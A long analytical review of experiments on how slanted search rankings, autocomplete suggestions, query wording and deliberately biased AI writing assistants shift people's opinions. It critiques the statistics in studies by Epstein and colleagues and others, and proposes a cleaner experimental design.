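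The online experiment shows this more reliably because it had 700 people in each group. Pro-Gillard results gained Gillard 172 votes, or 25% of the group, and pro-Abbott results gained Abbott 88, or 13%. VMP was 37.1%, almost exactly the sum. Gillard also gained 44 votes in the control group, perhaps because the pages as a whole made a better case for her. Compared with the control group, the shifts were 18 percentage points towards Gillard and 19 towards Abbott, so the two biased rankings shifted votes by about the same amount.

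Pooling therefore corrects for pages that favour one candidate overall, an advantage missing from Zweig's critique. If the pages favour Gillard, they make the shift in her group look larger and the shift in Abbott's group look smaller, and these errors cancel when the shifts are added. Half of VMP is a reasonable estimate of the effect of one biased ranking compared with a neutral one. In the online experiment, that is a net gain of about 19 votes per 100 people, which is still a large effect for a few minutes of searching.

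Epstein and Robertson also used VMP in a formula for the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn, and Zweig rejected this use too. But VMP does not need to be halved in this formula when the race is close and has two candidates, because a voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two. Separately, percentages from a mock search engine may not carry over to real elections.

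### The Indian voters

VMP was only 10.6% in India. Gandhi gained 29 votes among the 709 people whose search results favoured him, Kejriwal gained 16 among 688, and Modi gained 32 among 753. Zweig put the effect at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate, and at 3% to 10% of those who had first chosen someone else and could therefore still be won over.

With three candidates, VMP is even harder to interpret. Zweig imagined three groups of 600 people, each evenly divided at first, in which the favoured candidate rose from 200 votes to 420. VMP would be 110%, a possible percentage increase but not a possible proportion of voters who can be swayed.

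The 2% to 4% estimate may be slightly low, because Zweig had no control group. Candidates generally lost votes among people whose results favoured a rival. Compared with those people, Gandhi and Kejriwal each gained about 5 percentage points from a favourable ranking, and Modi gained about 7. A comparison with neutral results would probably give figures between these and the original estimate. By any of these measures, the effect was much smaller than in the American experiments.

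Familiarity with the candidates is one likely reason for the gap between the American and Indian results. In the American online experiment, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the Australian candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The Indian experiment also differed in its pages, number of candidates and setting, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. Zweig also doubted that all the Indian participants were really undecided.

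### Where "20% to 80%" comes from

According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", and the shift can be much higher in some groups. For India, Epstein and Robertson's figures imply that 133 people switched to the favoured candidate after searching and 56 switched away. Counting both groups gives a shift of 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson left out the 56, which gives 19.8%.

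The researchers argued that a search engine could identify in advance the people whose opinions would move against the ranking's bias, and not show them the biased ranking. But the researchers identified these people only afterwards, by their answers. Some people change their minds whatever they read, so leaving out everyone who moved against the bias would produce a positive VMP even if the rankings had no effect.

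The 80% figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. (Zweig traced it to India, where the highest figure was 72.7%, for unemployed men from Kerala.) Zweig objected that the figure could be due to chance, because the researchers had compared many overlapping subgroups. The paper gave a margin of error of 62.5% to 97.5% for moderate Republicans, which implies that only about 20 of them had chosen the favoured candidate before searching. At the other extreme, VMP among conservative women in India was −11.8%. Neither number is a good guide to how those groups would respond in another experiment.

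Epstein and Robertson do not appear to have published a reply to Zweig, but their next paper reported how many people in each group switched in each direction, so readers can calculate shifts the way Zweig preferred. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, still uses the older range, describing the original experiments as showing that biased results can easily shift between 20% and 80% of undecided voters.

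### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with a different election and tested ways to reduce the effect. They recruited 3,600 people from 39 countries, 86% from the United States, in the days before Britain's 2015 general election. The candidates were David Cameron and Ed Miliband. A third of participants saw ordinary results, a third saw a banner warning that the results were biased towards a named candidate, and the rest saw the banner plus a mark beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

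Without a warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% of the earlier online experiment. The banner reduced it to 22.1%, and the banner with marks to 13.8%. In the biased lists, the first 15 results favoured one candidate and the last 15 the other. People who could see the marks clicked noticeably more on the 16th result, the first to favour the other candidate, and spent noticeably more time on it.

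The warnings may also have worked by provoking resistance. Among people whose results favoured Miliband, 5 out of 400 stopped supporting him when there was no warning, and 24 did when they saw the banner and marks. Epstein and colleagues suggested that people push back when they learn of an attempt to persuade them. The experiment can't separate this from a demand effect, which could produce the same pattern because participants could more or less tell from the banner what the study was about.

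The biased rankings shifted voting preferences more among people who noticed the bias without being warned. Only 8% of people in the biased groups without a warning commented on the slant, and their VMP was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for the others. The 2015 online experiment had a smaller gap in the same direction. The researchers speculated that people trust search engines so much that they take a slanted list as a sign of the candidate's merit. But people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and those who read the results closely may have been more likely both to spot it and to be persuaded by the pages.

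The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is the difference that a slanted order of results makes compared with a balanced one. The researchers concluded that only alternating between pages favouring each candidate eliminated the effect completely. But alternating the results eliminates SEME by definition, because the alternating list was the balanced order used as the control condition.

Without a warning, 91 of the 400 people in the control group switched candidates, 52 to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. In the groups with biased results, 106 and 105 people switched. The bias hardly increased the number of people who switched, but mostly changed which candidate they switched to. This is what one would expect of people who have just read two short biographies and have no firm preference yet.

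Epstein and colleagues called their results an upper bound on how much biased rankings influence undecided voters. They had chosen the most one-sided pages they could find, and their participants were unlikely to have strong opinions about British politicians.

### Beyond elections

Epstein and Li used the same method on three topics in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, the source of the "born gay" example of an attitude shift. They published it in 2024 but had collected the data in March 2016. All 1,137 participants had said they had no strong beliefs about their topic. The researchers again measured the percentage increase in people choosing the favoured side, which was 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on whether fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas) is helpful or dangerous, and 17.8% on whether people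 are born gay or choose to be.

Ratings on the 11-point scale also shifted, by a *d* of about 0.3 to 0.5 after subtracting the control groups' changes. Participants said they were much more familiar with the arguments about sexual orientation than with those about AI or fracking, and sexual orientation had the smallest percentage increase. This is consistent with familiarity offering some protection, but three topics are too few to establish it.

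The researchers did not mask the slant, and 38% of participants noticed it for AI, 50% for fracking and 29% for sexual orientation. A demand effect is therefore a more serious possibility than in the masked experiments.

The table compares all these experiments on a simpler scale. The last column shows the net number of people who moved to the favoured side for every 100 who saw biased results.

| Experiment | People who saw biased results | VMP or equivalent (%) | Net gain per 100 people |
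|---|---|---|---|
| Australian candidates, San Diego, no mask | 68 | 48.4 | 22.1 |
| Australian candidates, San Diego, 4th result swapped | 68 | 63.3 | 27.9 |
| Australian candidates, San Diego, 3rd result swapped | 68 | 36.7 | 16.2 |
| Australian candidates, US online | 1,400 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Indian candidates, during the campaign | 2,150 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| British candidates, no warning | 800 | 39.0 | 19.1 |
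| British candidates, banner | 800 | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| British candidates, banner and marks | 800 | 13.8 | 6.5 |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 25.0 | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 30.9 | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 17.8 | 9.5 |

In each of two large experiments with unfamiliar candidates, the net gain was about 19 people in 100. Gains were smaller for the three issues and smallest among voters choosing between politicians they knew well. Epstein and his collaborators ran all of the experiments, almost all of them with the same mock search engine, so independent tests are especially valuable.

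### The order of the results, or the pages people read?

A slanted ranking could change opinions in two ways. People might give more weight to a page because it is ranked first (an order effect), or they might adopt the view that most of the pages they read support (an exposure effect). In the SEME experiments the two go together, because people mostly read the top results.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether order effects cause the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose their analysis after seeing the data. Participants with mild opinions on one of five debated topics saw search results that were balanced overall but had one of three levels of ranking bias. Attitudes changed by about the same amount at every level of bias.

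This is evidence against a simple order effect, but not against all influence from search results. In an exploratory analysis, Draws and colleagues found signs that people moved towards the majority view among the results they had examined. This evidence is weaker than the planned test because people chose which results to open, so those already leaning one way may have opened more pages on that side.

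The candidate ratings in the 2017 experiment also suggest that the content of the pages matters. When results alternated, the average rating of each candidate fell by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, presumably because the pages included a lot of criticism of both. When the results favoured Cameron, his rating fell by only 0.35 points and Miliband's fell by 2.06. The biased list helped Cameron by exposing people to much less criticism of him and more of Miliband, not by raising their opinion of him above where it started.

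The same thing happened in the experiment on answer boxes that Epstein and colleagues ran with the Australian candidates. In a condition with biased rankings and no answer box, the VMP was 44.1%. The favoured candidate's average rating fell from 7.10 to 6.90, while the other candidate's fell from 7.07 to 4.42. If much of the shift comes from criticism of the opponent, then the size of SEME depends on how damaging the available pages are as well as on their order, so equally slanted rankings may not help two candidates equally.

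An exposure effect would also help explain why marking each result worked better than a banner alone, since the marks led people to read more of the other side. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested similar labels on 203 people, showing whether each result was for, against or neutral on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. The labels led people to click on a wider range of views, but their opinions showed no sign of systematic change. Unlike the people in the SEME experiments, these participants already held opinions on the topics, and reading more varied results may do little to change existing opinions.

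### One search or many

Participants in the SEME experiments saw one set of results for one fixed query. In ordinary use, people rephrase their queries and search again, so the influence of a slanted ranking might build up or wear off. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) tested sessions of three queries on debated topics with 1,321 people. The researchers varied the slant of each results page by changing the rank or number of results on each side, or by obscuring some of them. Most of the change in attitudes came with the first query.

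Epstein's group reached a different conclusion in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), reporting that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts. The two findings are compatible if later exposures add to the shift, but by less than the first. They could also differ because one study involved debated topics, on which people often already have opinions, and the other included voting preferences, which are easier to change when the candidates are unfamiliar.

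Nobody knows how long the shifts last. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged in 2015 that the shifts they found might be temporary, since attitude changes in laboratory experiments sometimes fade within hours. Epstein and Li did not measure long-term effects either. Participants gave their second answer minutes after closing the search page, with the last article they had read still fresh in their minds.

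## Do search suggestions change opinions, or only the searches people make?

In the SEME experiments, the researchers fixed the search query. In an ordinary search, a person types a name and perhaps picks a suggestion, so the suggestions may decide which page of results the person reaches. The search suggestion effect (SSE) is the shift in preferences that Epstein's group attributes to which suggestions a search engine shows. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Aries and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on it, of which only the fifth measured opinions. The other four measured clicks. The figures come from a 2023 preprint, and *Computers in Human Behavior* published the final version a year later.

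### Which suggestions people say they would click

The first experiment took place during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The 609 participants imagined that they had googled "Tim Kaine", the Democratic candidate for vice president, and picked the suggestion they would be most likely to click. Each list had four suggestions and a fifth option for typing something else. One list included "Tim Kaine scandal", and a second had "Tim Kaine office" in the same place. Another two lists differed in the same way for the Republican candidate, Mike Pence. Participants saw no search results after choosing.

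The scandal suggestions drew 41.6% of clicks, about twice the share expected from random choice among five options, and 5.8 times as many as the "office" suggestions. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to unpleasant things than pleasant ones. But "office" is a weak comparison, because few people who want to learn about a candidate need to know about his office. In the second experiment, with 1,126 people, "scandal" was also compared with other words, such as "news" and "bio", and the ratio fell to 2.6.

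The first experiment gave a much higher ratio, 14.8, among undecided voters. It is based on 57 clicks against 4, so a few more clicks on "office" would have halved it. The percentages also imply that undecided voters made only about 110 choices on the lists with "scandal", when the 155 undecided voters in the sample should have made 310.

The position and wording of a suggestion and the length of the list all affected what people clicked. In the second experiment, "scandal" got nearly half the clicks when it came first, and fewer the lower it appeared. In the third, researchers asked 542 people about Donald Trump's grandfather, Frederick Trump, and used published ratings of how pleasant words are. "Suicide", one of the most unpleasant words, had a 45% chance of being clicked, compared with 10% for each of the milder words. In the fourth, researchers varied the length of the list for 302 people.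 A negative suggestion ("execution" or "racism") got 51% of clicks in a list of two, 39% in a list of four and 23% in a list of eight.

In this fourth experiment, a list of two suggestions was better than a list of four at getting people to click the negative one. The researchers nevertheless concluded that four suggestions, the number Google showed on computers from 2010 to 2017, give an engine the most control. They reasoned that people type their own query more often when a list is very short (30% did so with two suggestions and 25% with four), but the 51% already accounts for this.

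The suggestions people chose also varied with their politics. In the second experiment, liberals chose "Pence scandal" 48.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 30.0% of the time, while conservatives chose "Pence scandal" 24.0% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 51.0% of the time. The same slanted list can therefore lead people to different searches depending on what they already think.

These were imagined clicks, and real clicks are hard to interpret as evidence of influence. In *How users interact with query suggestions*, 18 people did 21 search tasks each. They adopted a suggestion in 54% of their queries, and when they didn't, what they typed matched a suggestion almost 80% of the time. Someone who picks a suggestion may only be saving keystrokes on a search they had already decided on. To measure how much suggestions change what people search for, researchers need to know how many people would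 have typed the same thing unprompted. Epstein and colleagues could have estimated this by counting how many people typed "scandal" when the list didn't offer it, but they don't report that count in the preprint.

### The fifth experiment

The fifth experiment followed the SEME procedure, again with the Australian candidates Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard. The participants were 340 Americans who knew little about either candidate.

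One group went straight to a page of results that favoured one of the candidates. The other three groups first saw a candidate's name in the search box with four suggestions under it, and had to click one. The suggestions were all positive for one group, all negative for another, and three positive and one negative for the last. Clicking a positive suggestion led to results that favoured the named candidate, while clicking a negative one led to the same results in reverse order, which favoured the rival.

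The table gives vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage change in votes for a candidate after the search. In the first row, that candidate is the one the results favoured, and in the others it is the one named in the search box. The preprint reports only the percentages, so the vote counts are whole numbers reconstructed to fit the percentages, the subgroup figures and the significance tests.

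| Suggestions shown | People | Votes, before → after | Switched to / away from the candidate | VMP (%) | Net change per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 48 → 67 | 22 / 3 | +39.6 | +22.9 |
| Four positive | 91 | 45 → 67 | 25 / 3 | +48.9 | +24.2 |
| Four negative | 82 | 37 → 22 | 2 / 17 | −40.5 | −18.3 |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | 40 → 37 | 11 / 14 | −7.5 | −3.6 |

The first three shifts were statistically significant and the last was not.

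These results don't isolate a direct effect of suggestions on opinions, because every click led by design to a page with a matching slant. Someone who clicked a negative suggestion about Abbott and then turned against him may have reacted to the suggestion, or to 15 minutes of reading criticism of him. No group saw suggestions without results, or with results unrelated to the click.

Comparing the first two groups comes closest to a test, because both saw the same results and only one saw suggestions. The favoured candidate gained almost the same number of votes in each, 24 per 100 people with positive suggestions and 23 without. The VMP was about nine points higher with suggestions (48.9%, against 39.6%), mostly because the candidate started with fewer votes in that group (49%, against 58%), which made a similar gain a larger percentage increase. When participants rated their preference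 on an 11-point scale, the group without suggestions moved slightly further (by 1.90 points, against 1.56).

The all-negative group shifted by 18 votes per 100, compared with 23 for the people who saw only slanted results. If negative suggestions had turned people directly against the named candidate, the all-negative group should have shifted more.

With fewer than 100 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a sizeable direct effect. The comparison of the first two groups is compatible with an effect anywhere from about 14 fewer votes per 100 to 16 more. Fifteen minutes of one-sided reading could also have hidden any effect of the four short suggestions. Epstein and colleagues did not predict a direct effect. They expected similar shifts in the first two groups because both saw the same search results.

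### One negative suggestion among three positive ones

In the mixed group, the single negative suggestion drew 45.2% of the clicks, and the researchers argued that it cancelled out the three positive ones. If suggestions work only through the results they lead to, it should be possible to predict the shift in this group from the others. The 54.8% who clicked a positive suggestion should have behaved like the all-positive group, and the rest like the all-negative group:

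0.548 × 48.9 − 0.452 × 40.5 ≈ +8.5

The observed figure was −7.5. In votes, the same calculation predicts a gain of about four among the 84 people, but the candidate lost three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the result is only weak evidence against the indirect-only account. The gap is in the direction that a direct effect would produce, since people who clicked a positive suggestion had also seen the negative one.

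The prediction is also approximate because it assumes that people who choose a negative suggestion respond to the results the same way as people who had no other choice. Those who chose it may already have had doubts about the candidate, and so been easier to sway.

An apparently earlier run fits the indirect-only account better. In a white paper also called *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) described the same four conditions with 661 people. They had submitted their summary on 19 September 2017, the day data collection began for the 340 people in the preprint. The VMPs were 37.1% with no suggestions, 35.6% with four positive suggestions, −43.4% with four negative ones and 1.8% with the mixture. The white paper gives the negative suggestion's share of clicks in the mixed group only as "more than 40%". At exactly 40%, the indirect-only prediction is a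 VMP of about 4%, close to the observed 1.8%.

In this run, people who saw positive suggestions shifted slightly less than people who saw none, whereas in the later run they shifted more. Such a reversal would be expected if the suggestions had little or no direct effect on opinions.

### Can suggestions turn 50/50 into 90/10?

Both versions of the study make a claim about undecided voters that does not follow from the results. The white paper says that manipulating suggestions can turn an even split among these voters into a 90/10 split, and the preprint says "more than" 90/10.

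When a group starts evenly divided, VMP equals the winning margin in percentage points. With the largest VMP, 48.9%, the favoured candidate goes from 50 votes in 100 to 50 × 1.489, or about 74, for a 74/26 split.

The researchers reached a larger margin by adding the results of separate groups. The white paper adds 35.6 (all positive) and 43.4 (all negative) to get 79. That sum is the distance between two imaginary electorates, one that sees only positive suggestions about a candidate and one that sees only negative ones. No single electorate can be in both positions. The preprint adds 39.6 and 48.9 to get 88.5, which is even harder to justify because both groups were moving towards the favoured candidate and one of them saw no suggestions.

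The researchers were mainly worried about a subtler manipulation, in which a search engine removes negative suggestions for a favored candidate but keeps them for the rival. We can roughly estimate its effect from the table. Suppose half of undecided voters look up the favored candidate and see four positive suggestions, while the other half look up the rival and see the mixture of positive and negative ones. The favored candidate gains about 24 votes per 100 voters in the first half and 4 per 100 in the second, an average of 14, which would turn an even split into 64/36.

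That would still decide most elections, but it assumes everyone clicks a suggestion and each click leads to strongly slanted results. Epstein told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the measured impact was "likely the upper limit" of the effect in real use, although he expected repeated exposure to add to it.

### What real queries lead to

Outside the laboratory, an indirect effect depends on how much the wording of a query changes the results. In the fifth experiment, the researchers had decided this in advance. Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined it in 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly using real Google results, in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

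The narrow search effect is a chain of three steps. People word their queries to match what they already believe, the search engine returns pages that match the wording, and those pages leave the belief largely unchanged. In a study of 768 people, the first step was real but weak. Participants wrote queries on six topics, and the share of queries that favored one side ranged from 9% (future crime rates) to 34% (the economic effects of coronavirus). The correlation between a person's belief and the direction of their query ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match.

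The effect of the wording on beliefs was much stronger. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and had them run it on Google, without altering the results. Beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the query on all six topics. The effects were large for a single search, with a *d* of 0.29 for crime rates, 1.08 for the health effects of caffeine and 1.39 for nuclear energy.

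In another study, the wording of a search affected what people did. Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

Accepting a suggestion also puts a particular query into the search box, so these studies roughly show how large an indirect effect can be. They probably overstate it, because people who are free to choose are less likely to run a query that goes against their views.

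Leung and Urminsky also ran a small follow-up that comes closest to separating the effect of a query's wording from the effect of its results. They gave each of 251 people one of three queries about caffeine (benefits, risks, or both) and showed everyone the same balanced results, which participants believed were for their own query. Beliefs did not differ measurably between the groups (*p* = 0.52).

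This is good evidence that the large effects came from the search results and not from a demand effect. It is weaker evidence against a direct effect of suggestions, because with about 84 people in each group, the follow-up would probably have missed an effect of *d* = 0.2. "Caffeine health risks" is also a bland phrase that most people would accept as a topic, whereas "Tim Kaine scandal" implies that something happened.

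The whole chain, from prior beliefs through queries to later beliefs, had a smaller effect than its strongest step. In a study of 751 people, half searched with their own query about caffeine and half with a balanced one. Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs afterwards with a coefficient of 0.64 in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The direction of people's queries accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, so people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons.

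Asking people to do a second search did not weaken the link between their old and new beliefs. Asking them to first consider how the opposite query might have changed their view narrowed the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, but did not close it.

Changing the results worked better. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that could show results for something other than what people typed. In one study, 770 people searched for information on how thinking abilities change with age. Those who received balanced results without being told had a more favourable view afterwards than those who received results for their own query (an average of 3.88 against 3.28), and found the results just as relevant and useful. A chatbot prompted to give balanced answers had a similar effect. The studies show that broader results change beliefs, but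 the more favourable view is not necessarily more accurate.

### When one word leads to bad sources

People also use search engines to check things they have read, and the result again depends on the words they type. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge popular news articles that professional fact-checkers had also judged, and encouraged some of them to search online first. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to rate a false article as true, by 6 to 7 percentage points in the first four and 11 in the fifth. In the second experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

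In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of the queries were the false article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% brought up at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of that gap came from the article itself appearing in the results, but without it the figures were still 57% and 18%.

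One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Queries with "famine" but not "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of those with "engineered famine" returned at least one. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it leads mostly to sites that repeat the story. An autocomplete system that suggested "engineered famine" to someone who had typed "famine" could therefore affect that person's opinion indirectly by adding a single word. Aslett and colleagues did not test this, because they neither varied nor recorded the suggestions people saw.

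They also found that the rise in belief was concentrated among people who saw unreliable sites in their results. *d* was 0.29 when at least a tenth of the results were unreliable and 0.01 when all of them were very reliable. But people chose their own queries, so those who found unreliable sources may have differed in other ways. For example, people who scored lower on digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline as their query.

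Searching can also make people's beliefs more accurate. It raised belief in true articles by 7 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching than before. If suggestions change beliefs mainly through the search results they lead to, their effect on accuracy will vary in the same way.

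### How autocomplete might change an inquiry

Miller and Record argue that suggestions affect what people learn even when nobody clicks them. People might assume the list covers all the options, or shows what most people consider relevant, and change their query accordingly. They might add a word to exclude something they have just seen. They might also stop searching, either because a suggestion seems to answer the question or because an empty list seems to mean that there is nothing to find. If they stop, they read no results, so any change in belief is a direct effect of the list.

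Memory could strengthen such an effect. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google because it suggested "prostitute" and "escort" after her name. Miller and Record imagine someone who dismisses the suggestion but later remembers the claim and forgets where they read it. They cite psychological findings that people often misremember the source of what they know, and that a message presented with a reason to doubt it can become more persuasive over time as people forget the reason (the "sleeper effect").

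A suggestion can also raise a question that a person had never considered. Miller and Record cite an analysis that found American parents google "is my daughter overweight?" about twice as often as the same question about a son, although boys are slightly more likely to be overweight. Even if the suggestion reflects a common worry, the engine also shows it to parents who had no such worry.

The argument is plausible, but its evidence comes from research on memory and persuasion in other settings, not from experiments with autocomplete. Miller and Record also see a benefit in exposure, because autocomplete shows people what others wonder about.

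They rule out the alternatives and conclude that the search company bears most of the responsibility for harmful suggestions. Searchers as a group have no organisation through which to act. A single searcher has only a tiny influence on the list and can't see that influence. They also argue that software can't judge whether a phrase is harmful in context. This argument is weaker now that language models judge context far better, but someone still has to decide which suggestions to remove.

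They argue that the company should remove suggestions that come from organised manipulation, reinforce damaging stereotypes about disadvantaged groups or defame individuals, but leave the results unchanged for anyone who types the full query. This policy makes sense whether suggestions change opinions or only searches, because it prevents both unwanted exposure and detours to bad pages.

### The missing experiment

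No published experiment appears to have measured people's opinions after showing them search suggestions without the results. The tools for such an experiment exist, since both Epstein's group and Leung and Urminsky have built search engines that control what people see.

The main change would be to break the link between the click and the results. Participants could look up something harmless, such as where each candidate was born, and see a randomly chosen list of suggestions as they typed the name. Chance would then decide what came next:

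| What follows the suggestions | What a difference between the positive and negative lists would measure |
|---|---|
| No results, only questions about the candidates | The direct effect alone |
| The same balanced results for everyone | Any direct effect that survives further reading |
| Results that match the suggestion clicked | The direct and indirect effects together |

To measure the indirect effect separately, the researchers could pair each person in the last row with someone who sees the same page of results but no suggestions. To separate the effect of seeing suggestions from the effect of accepting them, they could make the suggestions unclickable for some participants, who would see the list but have to type the whole query.

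The groups would have to be much larger than in the fifth SSE experiment, which could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.4 or larger. Some participants should answer again a week or two later because, under the sleeper effect, a direct effect could grow after people forget where they saw the claim.

The list should also appear as briefly as it does in real use. Epstein and colleagues note that real suggestions are often visible for only a fraction of a second, but their participants had to study the list before they could continue.

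## Do AI writing suggestions change what writers think?

Writing assistants have no results page, so researchers can use them to measure the direct effect of suggestions, which the search experiments could not isolate. They set the assistant to favour one side of an issue, let people write with it and then ask for their opinions. In two large studies that did this, opinions moved towards the assistant's side.

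### The first test

Jakesch and colleagues showed 1,506 Americans a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and asked each to reply in at least five sentences. They randomly assigned 507 people to a control group with no assistant, 508 to an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to one that criticised it. Hidden instructions kept each assistant to its position.

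Another 500 people then labelled the replies sentence by sentence. Without an assistant, participants called social media good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The researchers report that the favourable assistant made people about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical one about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, rather than doubling to 56%. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average reply by about 0.29 (*d* = 0.5).

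Some of the shift came from text the assistant wrote. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, took 11.5% entirely from the assistant and produced the rest jointly. People who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38, and those who took four to six minutes shifted by 0.20. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that the convenience of accepting suggestions explained only part of the effect. That is probably right, but the difference between these groups doesn't measure how much it explained, because accepting text also makes people finish sooner, so the fast group partly consisted of people who had accepted a lot.

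The survey after the task is better evidence of what people thought. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society and 33% said that it isn't. Among people who used the favourable assistant, 45% said that it is good (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way (*d* = 0.19). Both effects are less than half the size of the effect on what people wrote.

The two shifts are nearly equal and opposite, which suggests that the direction of the assistant's slant mattered and that merely having an assistant made little difference. The gap between the two assisted groups was about 0.4 standard deviations.

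The study relied on people's later recollections of what they had thought beforehand, and the assistant had shifted those recollections too. Someone it had persuaded might remember having agreed all along, and would then be counted as someone whose opinion had not changed.

The study also covered one topic, chosen because few people have entrenched views on it, and the researchers deliberately made the slant strong. (*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, from 2026, belongs to a separate line of work on AI help without an imposed slant.)

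### Five more issues

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues filled several of these gaps in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. They preregistered both experiments.

In the first experiment reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 participants wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group had no help. Another saw inline suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without an assistant.

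Everyone then answered questions about testing and several unrelated topics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, and also closer to it than the people who had read the list.

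A shift of 0.45 points is fairly large on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation can be at most about 2, when half the people choose 1 and half choose 5, so *d* is at least 0.22, about the same as in 2023. With a more typical standard deviation of 1.2, *d* would be nearly 0.4. The newer study used different topics and a different model, and either could explain a larger effect.

All the suggestions in this experiment leaned the same way, so we can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having an assistant at all. The 2023 results ease this concern somewhat, since having an assistant seemed to make little difference there.

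In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, suggested liberal or conservative text depending on the topic. Science News describes a participant who began an answer on the death penalty with "In my view". The assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

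People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, and the control group showed no such movement.

Asking for people's opinions weeks ahead avoids much of the problem that discouraged Jakesch and colleagues from asking beforehand, because people are less likely to have their earlier answers in mind. The experiment in *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change* left a gap of seven days for the same reason. Other events, such as an execution in the news, could change people's opinions during the delay. But that explanation is unlikely here, because the control group lived through the same weeks and its opinions stayed steady.

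### Did people who accepted nothing change their minds?

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, but Dolan reports that their views shifted too. Williams-Ceci thought that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". If that is right, an assistant can change the minds of people who believe they are ignoring it.

The evidence that suggestions affect people who accept none of them is weaker than the evidence for the overall shift. Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without an assistant, but those who had one chose whether to accept its suggestions after seeing them. The control group must also contain people who would have accepted nothing, but they cannot be identified because they were never offered suggestions. Comparing the non-accepters with the whole control group therefore mixes the effect of exposure with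 the effect of whatever made the non-accepters refuse.

Suppose that the control group averages 3.0 and the non-accepters average 3.2 (invented figures). The effect of exposure depends on what the non-accepters would have answered if they had never seen the assistant:

| Non-accepters' average without the assistant | Effect of exposure on them |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 3.2 | none |

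The first row applies if the people who turned down suggestions praising testing were those who dislike it. The 2023 study gives this some support, since people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. In that case the simple comparison understates the effect of exposure, and Williams-Ceci's claim is stronger than it looks. But people also refuse suggestions for reasons unrelated to the assistant's opinion. Confident writers, for example, may not want help, and they may also have done well in tests at school and so think better of them. That would move the answer towards the last row.

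The finding is also not quite clear. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that the non-accepters shifted, or that the average shifted with the non-accepters included. Including them is the right way to analyse a randomised experiment, but the average could then shift even if none of them did. If 70% of people shifted by 0.64 points and the rest didn't shift, the average shift would still be 0.45. Dolan, Science News and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* all took the stronger reading, that the non-accepters shifted.

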